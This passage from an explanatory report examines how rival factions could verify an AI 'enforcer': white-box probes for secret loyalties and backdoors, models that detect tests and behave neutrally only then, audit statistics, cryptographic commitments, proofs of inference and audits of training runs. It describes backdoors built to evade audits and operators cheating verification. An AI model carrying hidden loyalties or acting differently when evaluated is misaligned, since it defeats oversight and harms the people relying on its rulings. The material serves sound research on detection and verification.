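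The results depended heavily on the training method. A quirk that was easy to read in one model could be almost invisible in another that behaved the same way. The training methods that left the clearest traces also varied with the quirk, the white-box technique and the underlying model. Methods closer to how companies train models often left fainter traces than the usual laboratory shortcut. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a technique's success on current test models is doubtful evidence that it will work elsewhere. They got little useful information from sparse autoencoders, which had been used in the 2025 auditing game. But their models had only about a billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

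How well an auditing tool works also depends on the behaviour it is used to find. In *How to train your model organism*, all three white-box methods helped an auditing agent find racial biases. But one of them, which alters the model's internal activity, reduced the agent's success rate by 21 percentage points on models biased by age. A tool that helps auditors find political flattery might therefore be useless or even harmful when they look for loyalty to Blue, so they need to test their tools on loyalties specifically.

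### A probe for loyalty

Researchers have already trained narrow secret loyalties that black-box audits failed to detect, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. In *LoyalLens*, a small project from a July 2026 research sprint, 2vane tried white-box methods on the same kind of loyalty. The project compared pairs of nearly identical models, in which one favoured an invented principal and the other was neutral. A probe on their internal activity perfectly distinguished the two models in each pair, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the principal. If this worked on an enforcer, Green would not need to guess what triggers the loyalty.

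But the probe needs the neutral twin for comparison. Blue and Green would have one only if the developer had made it, and a dishonest developer could supply a twin with the same loyalty. A probe for one principal also did not work for another, so auditors would need a new pair of models for each suspect. The project has not been peer reviewed, and its models had fewer than two billion weights.

2vane also tried to distinguish fondness from loyalty. It plots how strongly a model favours the principal against how much the principal has at stake, and fits a line. The line's height measures fondness, or how much the model favours the principal in general. Its slope measures loyalty, or whether the principal's interests are a reason for the model to act. The supposedly loyal models favoured their principal, but the stakes did not affect how strongly they did so. The perfect score may therefore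 show only that a probe can detect fondness. A model that helped Blue only when an election was at stake would be a much harder test.

### Whether secret loyalties are tractable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes the optimistic argument that a secret loyalty must serve somebody in particular, so auditors can list the states, companies and executives with the means and a motive to corrupt the model, and test for loyalty to each. If a model had acquired bad aims by accident, those aims could be almost anything, and auditors would have little idea what to test for. The paper's argument is stronger for an enforcer than for a general chatbot, because fewer people would gain from controlling an enforcer's rulings.

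The safety organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that monitoring a model from outside has structural limitations, and that white-box methods, which use the model's internal representations, are more promising. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests inadequate for national security. They write that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that questioning misses, and they recommend combining these methods with audits of the training data. The 2025 auditing game fits that advice, but AuditBench fits it less well because its best tools did not look inside the model.

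A faction has good reason to doubt that interpretability can give it the assurance it needs. An enforcer has to know a lot about Blue to judge Blue's decrees, so its internal activity will contain a lot of information about Blue's leaders and plans whether or not it is loyal to them. Auditors would have to distinguish this knowledge from a disposition to help Blue. A narrow loyalty triggered by one odd phrase might leave almost nothing to find until the phrase appeared. Better tools cannot remove the doubt altogether, since mathematicians have proved that some backdoors in simpler models are undetectable.

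If Green's auditing methods are public, Blue's engineers can run them on a disloyal model before delivering it, and start again if the model fails. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that attackers could design backdoors to evade particular methods, and expect each side to keep adapting to the other.

Much of this dispute is over how reliable an audit has to be. The optimists are mainly arguing for a research programme. A method that caught most secret loyalties would justify that programme, because it would deter careless insiders and make sabotage harder. The doubters ask whether an audit could justify giving a model control over emergency powers, where one missed loyalty could decide an election. Methods good enough to justify the research could easily be too unreliable for that use, and present methods are too unreliable for it.

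### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. A disloyal enforcer could likewise act neutrally only during an audit. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can sometimes detect an evaluation and can then behave differently. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when two conditions hold at once, one of which never occurs in the developer's laboratory. For the enforcer, the conditions might be a disputed election and a working connection to the treasury.

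Besides adding realistic details to each test case, auditors could connect the model to a replica of the treasury's system and occasionally insert an invented decree into its ordinary work. They could also limit the information the enforcer receives. A model that receives only the decree and its evidence has fewer ways to tell a real election from an imaginary one than a model that can read the news, but it may also be worse at judging whether an emergency is real.

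Another approach requires white-box access. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised an evaluation, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved as though in real use, even when there were signs of a test. Green's experts could try this on the enforcer and see whether its rulings changed. The method depends on finding the pattern of activity that corresponds to recognising a test, and researchers can confirm that it has worked much more easily if they already know how the model behaves in real use.

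An honest judge might also notice that a case was invented, so recognising a test isn't itself a sign of disloyalty. But it makes good behaviour on that test less informative. If probes suggested that the enforcer had recognised 90% of the test cases as tests, Green should rely mostly on the other 10%.

### How much a clean audit should reassure a rival

Suppose that an audit catches 70% of disloyal models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. These figures are invented, and they probably overstate how well audits work, judging by the experiments so far. Blue thinks there is a 5% chance that the enforcer is disloyal, while Green thinks the chance is 50% because Blue's company built it. To work out how the audit's result should change its estimate, each faction can imagine 1,000 enforcers.

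| | Blue's estimate | Green's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal models that the audit flags | 35 | 350 |
| Disloyal models that pass | 15 | 150 |
| Honest models that the audit flags | 95 | 50 |
| Honest models that pass | 855 | 450 |
| Chance of disloyalty after a clean result | 1.7% | 25% |
| Chance of disloyalty after a flag | 27% | 88% |

After a clean result, Blue should think the chance that the enforcer secretly serves Blue is 15 in 870, or about 1.7%, and Green should think it is 150 in 600, or 25%. Both accept the audit and do the arithmetic correctly, but only Blue now considers the enforcer safe. If the audit flags the enforcer instead, Green is nearly certain that it is disloyal, while Blue thinks a false alarm is more likely.

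A clean result divides each faction's odds that the model is disloyal by three, because disloyal models pass 30% of the time and honest ones 90% of the time. Green's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3 and Blue's from 1:19 to 1:57, so Green's odds are still 19 times Blue's.

More audits would bring the factions' views closer together if each had an independent chance of catching a disloyal model. Green's suspicion would fall to 10% after two clean results and to about 0.4% after five. But audits that use similar tools will probably miss the same models. Suppose that no available tool can distinguish a third of disloyal models from honest ones, and that the tools always catch the rest. Each audit would still catch 70% of disloyal models overall, because it would also flag a tenth of the undetectable ones by accident. Green's suspicion would then fall to 25% after the first clean result and stay there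 after any further clean results. A new method that could detect some of those models would be more useful to Green than repeating the old audits.

The factions would also have to agree on the 70% catch rate and the 10% false-alarm rate. They could estimate these rates by giving the auditors 20 disloyal practice models and 20 honest ones, without saying which were which. If the auditors caught 14 of the disloyal models and wrongly flagged two of the honest ones, the rates would match the example. But with so few models, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, and the true false-alarm rate from 1% to 32%. Within those ranges, a clean result could reduce a 50% suspicion to anywhere from 11% to 44%.

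Even a precise catch rate would apply only to loyalties like those in the practice models. If Blue had rehearsed against the same tools until its model passed, the catch rate for that model might be no higher than the false-alarm rate, and Green would learn nothing from a clean result. Green therefore has reason to keep some of its methods secret until the developer hands over the final model, though Blue will find it harder to accept an accusation based on a method it has never seen.

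## Cryptographic commitments to a fixed model

If Green keeps an auditing method secret until the developer delivers the model, Blue may later suspect that Green invented the method to justify an accusation. Green can address this suspicion with a commitment, a published value that fixes a file or choice so that anyone can detect a later substitution. The factions can also use commitments on the enforcer, to tie each ruling to the model that their auditors examined.

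### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same result, but changing one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

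A commitment has to be binding, meaning that whoever made it can't later pass off a different file as the original. Publishing the file's hash achieves this. Some commitments also need to be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the file. A plain hash can fail to do this. If Blue commits to a prediction that is either "lawful" or "unlawful", Green can hash both words and see which one matches. Blue can prevent this by hashing the word together with a long random number. To open the commitment later, Blue reveals the word and the number, and Green repeats the calculation.

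The factions need hiding commitments for Green's unused audit methods and for the 50 worked rulings they sealed as a test, but not for weights they have already published. Two states might need hiding commitments for the weights of a leading model.

With a single hash of everything, Green could check one item only if it had all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the items separately and then hashing the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, is left. For four items, with H standing for the hash function, the calculation is:

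root = H( H( H(weights), H(prompt) ), H( H(code), H(legal texts) ) )

The operator publishes only the root. To show that a prompt is the committed one, the operator hands over the prompt, H(weights) and the hash of the other pair. Green hashes the prompt, combines the result with each of the other two values in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. The proof needs two extra hashes for four items and about twenty for a million, so the operator can also split the weights into a million pieces and prove that any piece belongs to the model.

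### A protocol for the enforcer

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law review article, proposes using cryptographic commitments to hold automated government decisions to account. Its goal is procedural regularity, which means that each person can know that the agency applied the same rule to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage anyone in particular. The agency commits to its decision rule, the facts of a case and the outcome. It then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed facts gives the committed outcome. If the agency uses the same commitment to the rule in every case, everyone can see that it did not keep a special rule for its enemies, even if the rule stays secret.

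Blue and Green could adapt this as follows.

1. Before the enforcer takes office, the operator publishes the root of a Merkle tree that contains the weights, the system prompt, the code and the legal texts. Both factions confirm that it matches the files their auditors examined.
2. When the government submits a decree, the operator publishes a commitment to the decree and all the evidence.
3. The enforcer rules, and the operator publishes the ruling with evidence that the committed model produced it from the committed case.
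4. The treasury and police systems check that evidence before they act on the ruling.

The code in step 1 has to include everything else that could change a ruling, such as the filters and the rule by which the model picks its next word. If that rule involves randomness, a dishonest operator could run a case repeatedly in private and publish only the ruling they wanted. If the enforcer would approve a certain decree 2% of the time, getting an approval would take about 50 attempts on average. Kroll and colleagues warn about this and propose generating all the random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, that no interested party controls. The factions could instead remove the randomness by having the enforcer always pick its most probable next word.

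Step 2 comes before step 3 for a similar reason. If the operator could see the ruling before fixing the evidence, it could reword the evidence until the model gave the answer it wanted. The operator could also leave out Green's submission. Green can guard against that by publishing a hash of the submission when sending it, so that everyone can check whether the committed case includes it.

Cryptography can prove where evidence came from, but not that it is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, points out that a system can prove that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it was raining. A satellite company's signature would likewise prove only that the company sent the photograph.

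Kroll and colleagues also mention a stronger kind of proof that would suit Blue and Green. An agency could prove that a person's credit score would have been the same if the person's gender had been reversed, without revealing how it calculates the score. The enforcer's operator could similarly prove that a decree would have received the same ruling if Blue and Green had changed places. The factions would have a swap test on every real case, as well as on the cases their auditors made up. This would roughly double the computation, since the operator would run and prove each case twice. Like any swap test, it would leave in place clues to the factions' identities, such as a flooded river town.

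### Showing that a ruling came from the committed model

A commitment doesn't prove which model ran. An operator could publish the root of an honest model but run a disloyal one, and the root would be the same. The evidence in step 3 has to show that the model that ran is the committed one, and there are three ways to provide it.

Green loads the committed files on its own computers, reruns the committed case and compares the result with the original ruling. When the model's choices were random, Green needed hundreds of runs to decide whether a ruling looked suspicious. Now one run should be enough, because the same files and case should produce the same words.

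The same model may give different answers on different chips, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Chips divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and a different chip may add the parts in a different order. The difference is usually tiny, but it can occasionally change a word, and every later word depends on that one. Allen and colleagues describe two solutions. A system called Verde fixes the order of the additions so that different chips give identical results. Another, TAO, allows chips to calculate differently and accepts differences within limits measured in advance. Exact agreement seems better for an enforcer, because Blue and Green could otherwise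 argue over whether a changed ruling was within the limits.

If Blue and Green still report different results, an outsider can find out who is wrong without repeating the whole calculation. Each faction saves a commitment to the state of its computer's memory after every step. The outsider asks both for the state at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if not, it began in the first. The outsider keeps halving the range until one step is left, then performs that step. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. *VeriLLM* (2025) instead saves work by rerunning only randomly chosen parts of the computation, which are selected after the operator has committed to its intermediate results. One honest checker is enough to expose a cheat, and Green would be highly motivated to be that checker.

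The operator can instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the ruling. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the weights could stay secret.

It is possible to check a calculation without repeating it. A model's work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C. Green picks a random list of numbers, r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. This is far quicker than multiplying A by B, because multiplying a table by a list takes much less work than multiplying two tables. If any entry of C is wrong, and Green picks each number in r from a million possibilities, the two answers will match with a probability of at most one in a million. Modern proof systems use random checks like this for every step of the model. They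 generate the random numbers from a hash of the operator's earlier messages, so that the operator can produce the proof alone and anybody can check it later.

These proofs now require much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer system and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The three sets of figures come from different hardware, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

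| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| What one proof covers | One run of the model | By default, one token that follows a given text | The whole reply |
| Proving time | 388 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
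| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Producing a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71–93 times what an ordinary service needs to read the same text. This overhead would be ruinous for a company that answers millions of questions an hour, but an enforcer might rule on only 500 decrees a year. Solberg's price is 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a case of 16,384 tokens, which would cost about 28 cents if the price rises in proportion to proving time, or around $140 a year for 500 cases. A larger model or real cases with thick bundles of evidence would cost more, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

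The model's accuracy may be a bigger problem. To avoid the rounding problem, Sable proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the operator has to run that version. On ordinary text, its most probable next token matched the original's in only 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored less than two percentage points below the originals on two standard tests, so the whole-number version isn't much less capable, but it could easily rule differently on a borderline decree. The factions would therefore have to audit the whole-number version, because tests of the original would be weak evidence of how it rules.

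They would also have to find out exactly what a proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check where a reply ends, so the operator could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof. If the enforcer wrote "The decree is lawful only if the election goes ahead", the operator could present only "The decree is lawful". Sable does check the ending, but it isn't a zero-knowledge system, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model. That wouldn't matter to Blue and Green if they had published the weights.

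Faster cryptographic checks exist, but they assume an opponent who puts less effort into cheating. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in the calculation and the checker traces one random path through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. Allen and colleagues explain that this kind of check works well against an operator who runs a different model, such as a cheaper one. An operator who wanted to steal an election would also be willing to fabricate the intermediate values, and they say that security against this is still an open problem.

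**Attestation.** The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip that runs the model. When the enforcer starts up, the chip hashes the files it loads and signs the result. Green checks the signature against the manufacturer's public list and the hash against the committed root. The chip can then sign each ruling. Allen and colleagues call this approach highly efficient, since the chip runs the model in the normal way and only adds a signature. This approach can also keep the weights secret.

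But Green would have to rely on the manufacturer. According to Song, this includes trusting the maker's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attackers who infer secrets from things like timing or power use. Researchers with physical access to servers have already broken attestation on current chips, and the enforcer's operator would always have that access to its own servers. Two states would also face the problem that the manufacturer might be based in one of them.

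If the weights are public, rerunning the model is the best method for Blue and Green. Each faction can do it without relying on anyone outside, and by Solberg's figures, running the model on 4,096 tokens costs about 0.15 cents. A proof is more useful for convincing people who can't run the model, or when the weights have to stay secret. Attestation could serve as an extra barrier, but on its own it seems too weak for a system that attackers would spend heavily to corrupt.

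### Public logs of commitments

The operator could still cheat by showing Green the root of the honest model and giving the treasury the root of a disloyal one. Green would audit the honest model and find nothing wrong, while the treasury would find that every ruling matched the root it had on file.

To prevent this, the factions could require the operator to enter every root in a public log, like the logs that browsers use for website certificates. The log is itself a Merkle tree, to which its keeper can only add entries. After each addition, the keeper signs a statement giving the number of entries and the log's root. Blue and Green compare the statements they receive. If both have a statement for 12 entries and the log roots differ, the keeper has shown them different logs, and the two signatures prove it to anyone. If Green's statement covers 12 entries and Blue's covers 15, the keeper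 must supply the few hashes that show that Blue's log begins with Green's 12 entries, and can't do so if it doesn't.

The log exposes a lie only if the factions compare statements through a channel that neither the operator nor the keeper controls. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or an official gazette, where changing one reader's copy would be very difficult. A blockchain, a record that many independent computers maintain together, would serve the same purpose. Since comparison might come too late to stop an unlawful decree, the treasury should also refuse any ruling whose model root isn't in a log statement that both factions have signed.

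### What a commitment would have revealed about Grok

These tools would help detect unauthorised edits like the one made to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, which xAI said had bypassed its review process. Users noticed that edit because Grok brought up violence against white people in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. A subtler edit, such as one that made Grok slightly more favourable to one politician, might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the prompts, as xAI did afterwards, wouldn't expose such an edit if the servers loaded a different prompt from the published one.

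If xAI had logged a commitment to the prompt and attached a proof or an attestation to every answer, the first answer under the altered prompt would have failed the check, even if it looked harmless. Song's design does this with a single commitment to the weights, the hidden prompt and the rule for choosing words, and every proof covers the whole prompt.

The failed check would have shown that something had changed, but not who had changed it or why. If xAI had kept the prompt secret, the check wouldn't have revealed the new instruction either. If whoever edited the prompt had also been able to log a new commitment, every answer would have passed. Outsiders would still have seen the new log entry, and its timing, 3:15 in the morning, might have made them suspicious.

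Two months later, Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered. A commitment would not have helped, because xAI was running the model and prompt it intended to run.

### How many rulings to check

If checking every ruling were too expensive, the factions could check a random sample. If the operator alters 1% of rulings, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered ruling, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If it alters one ruling in 10,000, the factions need about 30,000 checks for the same chance, which is sixty years of rulings at 500 a year.

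An operator who wanted to hand Blue an election would need to alter only one ruling. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered ruling among a year's 500, Green would have to check 475 of them. Sampling therefore deters an operator who cheats often, such as one who saves money by running a cheaper model, but it offers little protection against one who cheats once. The factions have to check every ruling that could decide who governs before anyone carries it out, because a check in December would be too late to restore an election that a decree postponed in November. Waiting a few minutes for a proof would be acceptable even in a real flood.

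At the prices above, the factions could check all 500. If they sample the minor cases instead, they should draw the sample only after the operator has published the rulings. Otherwise the operator will know which rulings it can alter without being caught.

The same reasoning applies to a proof that samples parts of a single ruling. Song's system checks a random selection of the steps in each reply, so a company can keep its normal arithmetic and doesn't have to prove the whole calculation. With the default settings, it checks 315 samples and accepts a reply if less than half of the computation and less than half of the words are wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by skipping work, and says it doesn't cover small changes to the output. That exclusion matters for the enforcer, because changing the single word "unlawful"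 to "lawful" reverses a ruling.

### Biased models and necessary repairs

A commitment fixes the model as it was when the operator made the commitment. If the model was already secretly loyal to Blue, every later check will confirm that the same disloyal model is still in use. Banerjee and Aarne say that security tools can flag a change to a program's code, but that poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. A hash can't reveal the poisoning either, because it happens before there is a model file to hash.

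The legal scholar Pauline Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, made a broader objection to Kroll and colleagues. She argues that technical tools can't guarantee that a decision process won't discriminate, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. A rule that a government applies identically to everyone can still be unfair to some of them. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to software verification, which can prove that a program matches its specification but not that the specification is lawful or wise. Their method shows Green that the enforcer applied the same model to Blue, but auditors would still have to judge whether that model should be applied to anyone, and their answers are open to doubt.

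The opposite difficulty is that the factions will eventually have to change even a good model. Someone will find a wording that fools it, or the constitution will be amended. Every update produces a new root, and the old audit doesn't automatically apply to the new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those no longer hold, since an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The enforcer's auditors could do this by naming the root in their report, so everyone would know when the report had expired.

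The Merkle tree helps show how large a repair is. If only the prompt's hash has changed, experts on both sides can read the new sentence and argue about it. They should still repeat the tests, because harmless-looking edits can change borderline rulings. If the hashes of the weights have changed, nobody can read the difference, so a saboteur could present a new loyalty as a repair. Unless the factions can also check the training that produced the new weights, they would have to audit the model from the beginning.

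Somebody must therefore approve each update, and the treasury's software can enforce whatever approval rule the factions choose by refusing any root without the required signatures. If the operator's signature is enough, the enforcer is no safer than Grok was. If both factions must sign, a faction that benefits from a fault can veto its repair. Suppose Blue is in office and testers discover that the enforcer accepts almost anything as a natural disaster. Blue then has a strong incentive to keep objecting to the repair until after the election.

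Blue and Green could let either faction suspend the enforcer but require both to agree to replace it. They would then need to decide what happens to decrees during a suspension. If decrees took effect automatically, Blue would suspend the enforcer just before issuing an unlawful one. If all decrees were blocked, Green could suspend the enforcer during a real flood and leave the government unable to spend relief money. Sending urgent decrees to a human court would avoid both problems, as long as the factions still had a court they trusted enough to use for a few weeks. They would also need a rule that no update applies to decrees already submitted, or a faction could time a repair to win a case.

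## Reproducible training and proofs of how a model was made

To avoid a completely new audit each time the developer retrains the enforcer, Blue and Green would have to confirm that the developer ran the agreed training code on the agreed data and did nothing else. Programmers have worked on a similar problem with ordinary software for forty years.

### Clean source code and a dishonest compiler

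People write programs as source code, which other people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a file that a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could secretly add harmful code to the programs it translates.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password for the attacker. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this, so the attacker adds a second trick that makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it translates its own source code. After building this compiler, the attacker can delete both tricks from the source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new compiler that people build with the old one will still contain the tricks.

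Reproducible builds are part of the remedy. Programmers remove everything that makes two translations of the same source code differ, such as the date or the order in which a computer lists its files. Several people can then translate the source code on their own computers and check whether the hashes of their results match the hash of the published program. This can reveal that a company published a program built from different source code, but it doesn't reveal Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same compromised compiler.

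David Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, deals with that case. If Green suspects a compiler, it translates the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. This produces a second version of the suspect compiler, which differs internally but should do the same job. Green then translates the same source code twice more, once with this second version and once with the suspect compiler itself. If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the two resulting files will be identical. If they differ, the suspect compiler may contain something that its source code doesn't. The unrelated compiler needn't be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

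For a model, the data and training code are the source, and the weights are the finished program. But Cesarano and Monperrus argue that reproducible builds don't carry over, because people can't normally reproduce trained weights bit for bit. A matching hash shows that Green has the right file, but not that the stated training produced it. Cost also differs, since translating a program usually takes minutes, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. And nobody can reliably predict what a model will learn from a given document.

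### Why training seldom repeats exactly

The rounding that can make two chips give different rulings also affects training. Double precision, a common format for storing numbers, keeps about sixteen digits, so the order of an addition can change the answer:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 1. But around 10¹⁶, double precision can store only even whole numbers, so −10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears. Model training usually uses far fewer digits, so a 1 can disappear when added to a number much smaller than 10¹⁶.

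A rounding difference in one training step changes the weights that the next step starts from. After tens of thousands of steps, two developers who honestly followed the same recipe will have different models.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, getting it on different kinds of hardware too. Common training software offers determinism. Reproducibility is harder because chips differ in more than the order in which they add numbers. Some round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Different makers' random number generators produce different sequences from the same seed. Changing the number of chips can also change the order of the training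 data.

Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, a company building a market for computing power, where buyers need to check the work of sellers they don't know. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes every chip follow the same rules. It fixes the order of additions and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. If one type of chip can't do something the others can, RepOps makes the others copy that chip's behaviour.

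Other projects have achieved exact repetition on a smaller scale. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training on three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights, for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes software that makes a finished model give the same answer across supported hardware, and that issues a receipt tying the answer to the model, prompt and settings.

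Training with rewards is harder to reproduce because the model learns from answers it writes itself, so one different word changes the training data. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a training run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the software that wrote the answers and the software that adjusted the weights produced results that matched bit for bit. Blue and Green would need something similar if they used rewards to teach the enforcer their constitution.

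### What open projects publish

A few developers publish much more than weights. The best-known example is probably OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Lambda's *Open model, open metrics* reports that the developers of Olmo Hybrid, a recent OLMo model, published its design, its training settings, the scripts that start the run and the definition of the data mixture. Lambda, a cloud company that helped train the model, calls the training "fully open and reproducible".

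That is true only in a loose sense. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone who followed the recipe of OLMo or a similar project exactly would still get slightly different weights, so they couldn't verify the published ones by comparing hashes. Outsiders can still check how a published model behaves. When Donaghy and colleagues ran a public OLMo 2 checkpoint on one exam, for example, it got exactly the published score of 26.9%. That result doesn't show how the developers made the checkpoint.

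Gensyn tried to close this gap with OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. It published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps, along with a tool that lets anyone rerun a step on an ordinary processor or graphics chip and compare the result with the hash. Engineering problems forced Gensyn to restart from a checkpoint several times, and it used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched. Gensyn ran these checks itself, and a successful audit by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

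The original run used 48 Nvidia H100 chips for almost 28 days, so one H100 would need more than three and a half years to repeat it. But the checkpoints divide the run into about 810 stretches. If 810 volunteers each repeated one stretch on an H100 that worked as efficiently as those in the original cluster, they could check the whole run in about 40 hours.

RepOps made training about five times slower than ordinary optimised software on the same chips. Hashing the model's state at every step made it nearly seven times slower, though Gensyn expects to remove most of the time hashing adds. Partly because of this slowdown, OPEN-1B trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model and did worse on most tests. It scored 25.9% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, which is about the same as guessing. OPEN-1B shows that a fully checkable training run is possible, but the model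 is too weak to judge emergency decrees.

Thompson would probably also have questioned RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues call it proprietary, and an auditor who uses Gensyn's tool to check Gensyn's model relies on Gensyn for both. Green could apply Wheeler's idea by commissioning an independent program that follows the same rounding rules. Matching hashes would then mislead Green only if both programs contained the same fault.

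### Checking a sample of the training

Repeating an entire run is too expensive for most models, so researchers have looked for ways to check only parts of it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that a developer give an inspector a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. The inspector can rerun the training between any two checkpoints and see whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. The paper took this step from proof-of-learning, an earlier method for settling who had trained a model, and added ways to decide which parts to rerun.

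One of these methods relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after being trained on it, an effect that fades as training continues. If the developer claims that the model was trained on a batch of documents between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the tenth should predict those documents noticeably better than the ninth. The inspector can test every checkpoint this way with a small sample of the data. The method also worked on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers had published the exact order of the training data, so outsiders have at least partly confirmed one project's account of its training.

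A dishonest developer might also invent a training history that leads to its final model. For example, it could take a model already loyal to Blue, claim that its weights were the random numbers from which training began, and add a little honest training on clean data. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing a single character in one document completely changes both, so a developer can't work backwards from a model it already has.

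In experiments on a small version of GPT-2, these methods exposed invented checkpoints, two runs spliced together, and data that the developer claimed to have used but hadn't. Undisclosed extra data was harder to detect, because an inspector can't test whether a model remembers a document the inspector has never seen. Rerunning the affected part of the training revealed it, even when it made up only 5% of the data in that part. But the inspector would have to choose that part to rerun, and Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. They say it can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. It also doesn't cover training with rewards.

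*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires rerun training steps to match the original exactly. A client hires a company to fine-tune a model, much as Blue and Green might. The company commits to a record of every step and regularly saves checkpoints, which contain everything needed to resume training. A random draw chooses the steps to check only after the company has committed to the record, and an auditor reruns them from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

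To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a model for 100 steps and planted two false reports and one skipped update. The draw selected ten steps. The auditor accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, because the record showed no change in the weights but the rerun showed that they should have changed. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults also found them.

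The auditor was somewhat lucky. If ten steps out of 200 are bad and the auditor checks ten at random, the chance of picking a bad one is 41%, and if only one is bad, it is 5%. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by favouring steps with unusual reported figures. When the company had made some weight changes larger than agreed, the auditor could check fewer steps for the same chance of picking a bad one, and audits took 49% less time in one test and 67% less in another. When the company had skipped updates, the bad steps looked ordinary, and audits took 38% longer with this method. The researchers also chose the number of checks knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not know.

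*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor use a different chip from the developer's. The auditor reruns a stretch of training, then calculates the gradient (how training would adjust each weight next) from the developer's weights and again from its own. The two gradients can differ only up to a limit, which is set using honest reruns on ten types of chip. Among the stretches that auditors checked, this test caught every case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered inputs, and it rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches.

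Any tolerance leaves some room for sabotage, so Su and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the limit and pushed a model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limit allowed. The attacker changed 86 of 100 answers when there was no check, 86 when it only had to pass a version of Choi and colleagues' memory test, and none under OVIG's limit.

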